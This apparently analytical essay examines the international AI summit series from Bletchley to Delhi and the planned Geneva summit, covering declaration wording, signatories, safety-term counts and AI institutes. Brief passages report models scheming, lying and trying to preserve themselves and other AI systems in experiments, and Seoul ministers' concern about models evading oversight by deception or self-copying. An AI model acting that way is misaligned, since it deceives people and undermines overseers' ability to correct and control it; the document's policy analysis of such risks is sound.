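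Twenty-two countries endorsed the guidance note on AI governance that Ravindran's group produced, but he said almost none would have done so had it been prescriptive. The group also proposed the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and safety methods for countries with few resources, but the Commons did not receive enough money to do its own development work.

He also acknowledged that frontier risks had changed quickly since February. New models could find software vulnerabilities on their own and exploit them in several steps, which he said people had not expected. It was unclear whether Indian models could do the same, because their developers had concentrated on other uses. Meanwhile, India would have to rely on foreign models to find and repair weaknesses in its software. This supports Carnegie India's concern about access but undermines the idea that frontier risks matter mainly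 to rich countries.

### What Leicht thought summits were good for

Leicht was less interested in how the summits divided their time between safety and development. He described Bletchley as a "slightly premature safety forum" and Paris as "a competition in naive boosterism" in *What AI Summits Are For*, an essay on his own website just before the Delhi summit. He was a visiting scholar at Carnegie then and has since become a fellow, according to his Carnegie profile. His description of Paris fits the investment announcements there well, but not the side events where people were still discussing safety.

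He argued that the series would not lead to international governance because AI now affects too many areas of politics for one specialised forum to manage, and because the United States and China will resist any outside attempt to control how they develop it. He thought summits could still help people who understand frontier AI explain to other governments what is coming. Those governments could then say what they need, negotiate trade deals and improve their national strategies. None of this requires a joint statement, so by his reasoning the US and UK refusals to sign in Paris matter little.

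Delhi made Leicht more pessimistic. In *The Delhi Gap*, he described a trade show for hundreds of thousands of people alongside a serious meeting on frontier AI that almost nobody attended except AI companies and the American delegation. Most countries seemed to assume that progress would soon level off and that "good enough" local systems would meet their needs. He feared they would later struggle to access the best models. Cuéllar had found the same crowds encouraging, because students and young professionals were trying to work out what AI meant for their jobs and families.

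Leicht openly assumed that frontier AI would be decisive, and conceded that the companies promoting this view have a financial interest in it. The hacking abilities that worried Ravindran a few months later support this assumption. But Leicht's account of Delhi casts doubt on his hopes for the summits. If governments were in the same city as the people who understood frontier AI and still did not attend their meeting, the summit was not a very good place for sharing information either.

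### Whether a wider agenda leaves room for loss of control

When Singh asked which risk people still do not take seriously enough, Cuéllar named loss of control. He compared advanced AI with corporations, which make collective decisions that no individual fully controls and have brought both great wealth and environmental disasters. He cited evidence of models scheming, lying and, in controlled experiments, trying to preserve themselves and other AI systems. He wanted governments to take the danger seriously but did not want to slow development.

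RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the Paris programme left out any follow-up with the companies on their Seoul commitments. A summit that large could surely have included one such session, so France's priorities are a better explanation for the omission than the breadth of the agenda.

Still, the record so far does not support Cuéllar's hope that attention to AI's benefits would draw more countries into discussing its risks. More countries took part in Paris and Delhi than at Bletchley, but the official texts contained less about the dangers of advanced AI. IAPS found no reference to frontier AI in the Delhi Declaration. The companies' new commitments in Delhi concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, and included no red lines like those in the Seoul commitments.

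For the next summit, in Geneva, Cuéllar suggested that countries share methods for detecting scheming by AI models and assessing the risk of losing control of them. He mentioned a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Bharadwaj wanted Switzerland to start discussions on a similar institution that would audit models independently, partly because many developing countries cannot afford their own audits. Such a body could serve both the safety and development agendas, but it would need access to the most capable models, and Ravindran observed that two countries control those.

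## Whether the refusals broke up the summit series

At Bletchley, the United States, Britain and China signed a joint statement on the dangers of frontier AI. A pessimist could argue that the refusals in Paris ended this kind of agreement. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which started the series, both refused to sign. By June 2025 both had also removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Both signed the New Delhi statement in February 2026, but it left out the dangers. On this view, the series continues in name only, because governments can sign together only when they agree on very little.

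Much of this is accurate, but the signatures, the safety agenda and the institutes did not all fare equally badly, and the refusals did not cause all of the damage.

### The signatures in New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Tejas Bharadwaj, one of Singh's co-authors, counted 92 countries plus the two organisations, which is two countries too many. Most of the lower figures in the press are early. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gave 86 countries on 21 February, the day the declaration came out. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining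 the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 91 countries and organisations a few days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined.

Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 51 signed again in Delhi. Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican did not, and neither did the African Union Commission. Six countries had signed at Bletchley but not in Paris, and all of them except Turkey signed in Delhi. Russia and Iran endorsed one of the summit series' declarations for the first time.

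Delhi also produced the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) also records a longer statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the day after the leaders' declaration. China signed neither Seoul text but did sign in Paris, where the United States did not. Since China had already missed one summit's declaration and signed the next, a single missing signature was never strong evidence of a permanent split.

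### What changed between the two texts

The new wording closely fits the reported American objections to the Paris Statement, which concerned existential risk, the environment, the United Nations and the language of inclusion. The Delhi signatories dropped the references to UN bodies, human rights and gender equality. They refer only to "existing international and other initiatives" and promise to respect national sovereignty. The words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration.

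The declaration still addresses the environment, but in a reduced form. The signatories recognise that AI makes growing demands on energy and natural resources, and they call for energy-efficient systems. The same paragraph presents affordable systems as a way to widen access and speed up local innovation. The declaration also keeps the idea of inclusion, in a section on using AI to "uplift all sections of society".

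Someone seems to have negotiated over the wording of the declaration's headings. According to Singh and colleagues, the summit had working groups on "inclusion" and on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching sections of the declaration are called "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". India had little reason to drop its own vocabulary, so the changes probably suited another government. The United States is the obvious candidate, though no official has confirmed this. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduced a revised draft on 10 February that already had the new headings and is almost identical to the final text, so any bargaining was largely over before the leaders met.

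The Biden administration had accepted such language in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which promoted gender diversity and environmentally sustainable AI and welcomed the UN's work.

Britain's stated complaints in Paris were about global governance and national security. The Delhi signatories do not discuss governance, and they recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" but say nothing about the security of nations. If those complaints were enough to stop Britain signing in Paris, it is hard to see why it signed in Delhi.

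Britain has signed every summit declaration that the United States signed, and both refused the one in Paris. Britain's signature in Delhi therefore strengthens the suspicion that it was following Washington, but doesn't prove it. Britain may also have signed because the Delhi text said less and so gave it less to dispute.

### Whether India balanced the rivals

Bharadwaj took the American and British endorsements as a sign of "India's success in balancing divergent approaches to AI". Some evidence supports this view. A year after Vance warned about deals with authoritarian regimes, the United States signed a text alongside China, Russia and Iran. It also accepted a section on "democratizing AI resources", which calls for more affordable access to the technology. China also compromised. IAPS reports that the head of China's delegation, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, argued in Delhi for deeper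 cooperation on global AI governance, but China signed a declaration that doesn't contain the word "governance".

Governments may instead have agreed because the text committed them to so little. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short document. The signatories mostly "take note" of projects, such as the Global AI Impact Commons database of AI applications, without promising to pay for them. Khaleej Times reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

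The American delegation did not soften its position to sign. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, firmly rejected global governance of AI at the summit. The delegation also had commercial reasons to be agreeable. It announced a Tech Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, to give other countries technical help, and a scheme to bring those countries' leading companies into the American "stack" of chips, models and infrastructure.

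IAPS found a similar problem with AI sovereignty, one of the summit's main themes. India meant building its own technology, France meant independence from a few powerful companies, and the United States meant that countries should run American technology under local control. Governments can easily sign a promise to respect national sovereignty because each can define the term in its own way.

India brought the rivals together mainly by leaving what they disagreed about out of the text. That omission explains their agreement better than Bharadwaj's reading does, especially for the United States, which gave up almost nothing.

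Governments and companies changed what they volunteered to do, but the earlier declarations were also non-binding and the companies' promises in Seoul were also voluntary. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, therefore overstated the change when it described the American signature as part of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures.

### What became of the safety agenda

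Bharadwaj tried to measure the decline of safety by counting references to "AI safety" in the four declarations. He found 15 in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in Delhi. He seems to have counted every word beginning with "safe", because the exact phrase is much rarer:

| Declaration | Bharadwaj's count | "Safe" and "safety" in the body | Exact phrase "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
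| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

His figure for Seoul is right only if it includes the title and the word "safeguards". The count falls steeply after Seoul by either method, but the exact phrase became more common between Bletchley and Seoul, even though the Seoul Declaration is much shorter than Bletchley's.

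A count like this can show that drafters avoided a word. The zero for Delhi suggests they did, since "safe" was in the working group's name and "secure" replaced it. The count is weaker evidence of what worried governments. One of the six references in Paris is just the name of the Bletchley summit. People can also confuse "safe" with "secure". The Brussels Times headline quotes the Delhi signatories as calling for "safe" AI, although they did not use that word.

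The contents of the texts are better evidence. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Seoul leaders' declaration, which Bharadwaj counted, does not name any specific danger of this kind. But in a second statement the next day, ministers discussed models that might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Bharadwaj lists India as a notable omission from Seoul, but India signed this second statement, as Australia's Department of Industry records.

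The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris Statement contains no thresholds and no mention of the plan, so the shared agenda lost its most concrete item. The American and British refusals to sign cannot have caused that loss, although American demands during the negotiations may have contributed to it. Britain, by contrast, complained that the text was too weak on security.

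The refusals may have had more influence on the Delhi summit's agenda. If India wanted an American signature, it had just seen which wording could lead the US to refuse. But India also had its own reasons to focus on development, and it could have chosen much the same agenda even if everyone had signed in Paris.

The companies' promises became milder as well. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, which could help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise limits which models a company may release.

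Some of the safety work has moved to other meetings. IAPS points to a scientific exchange in Singapore that is due to update a shared list of research priorities for AI safety. In Delhi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The governments did not take up his suggestion in the declaration.

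### The institutes and their network

More of the Bletchley agenda survived in the institutes than in the declarations. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bharadwaj describes the American centre as more favourable to innovation, with national security as its first concern.

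He writes that the institutes now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set international standards and test AI systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. He calls this a broadening from earlier concerns with bias and freedom of speech. It looks more like a change of emphasis, and partly a return to the original one, because the two fields the Bletchley signatories singled out were cybersecurity and biotechnology.

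The renamings fit the pessimistic view in one respect, since the two governments that refused to sign in Paris both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within months. But governments that signed were also changing course. Bharadwaj notes that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to reduce bureaucracy, promote innovation and give its AI Office more central oversight. China, another signatory, had meanwhile gained CnAISDA, a counterpart to the Western institutes. Whether a government signed in Paris is therefore a poor guide to what it did about safety afterwards.

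The international network of institutes is harder to assess. Leaders in Seoul said they aimed to build one, and their plans were fairly specific. According to a UK Government press release from the summit, members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor harmful incidents. The leaders' statement of intent added the possibility of joint evaluations and shared datasets.

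In April 2026 Cuéllar counted the network among governments' achievements. That same month, Bharadwaj wrote that the institutes had "previously" coordinated safety measures through international networks. Both could be right if the network still exists but does less. The test is whether its members still exchange information about particular models, and neither scholar gives evidence on that. It is well established that the two best-known institutes survive, but not that they still cooperate closely.

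### Preparations for Geneva

The series has hosts for its next two summits. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host the 2027 summit, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Switzerland is a natural choice for continuity because it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement in Seoul and the declarations in Paris and Delhi.

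The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities, which are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The return of "safe" is a small change from Delhi, and perhaps not deliberate. La Télé's French-language report, *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), describes the second priority only as reliable and responsible development and use. It puts the expected cost at nearly six million francs and says sponsors are to have no influence.

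In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Her task is to shape the summit and attract participants. Hassabis and Bharadwaj had both suggested institutions for AI modelled on CERN, but the government has not said that it will propose one.

Switzerland's stated aims are broad, and closer to the concerns of Paris than to those of Bletchley. In July its minister Albert Rösti spoke at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries and was one of the two projects the Paris signatories had reaffirmed. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, and said Switzerland wanted developing countries to take part in AI. He also wanted governance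 to be "operational".

A spring consultation had produced more practical suggestions. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found broad support for infrastructure that outsiders can audit and for tools that stay useful after the summit. Preparatory events now carry the official label "Road to Geneva". One in Lausanne in September covered sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

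It is unclear whether the United States and Britain will sign anything in Geneva. Britain's record suggests that its decision will depend partly on the American one. What Kratsios said in Delhi is still the best guide to the American position, and it suggests that Switzerland may have to choose between a declaration that deals with governance and one that the United States will sign. The Swiss government calls Geneva a summit on AI governance, but the Americans signed the declaration in Delhi only after the word "governance" had disappeared from the text.
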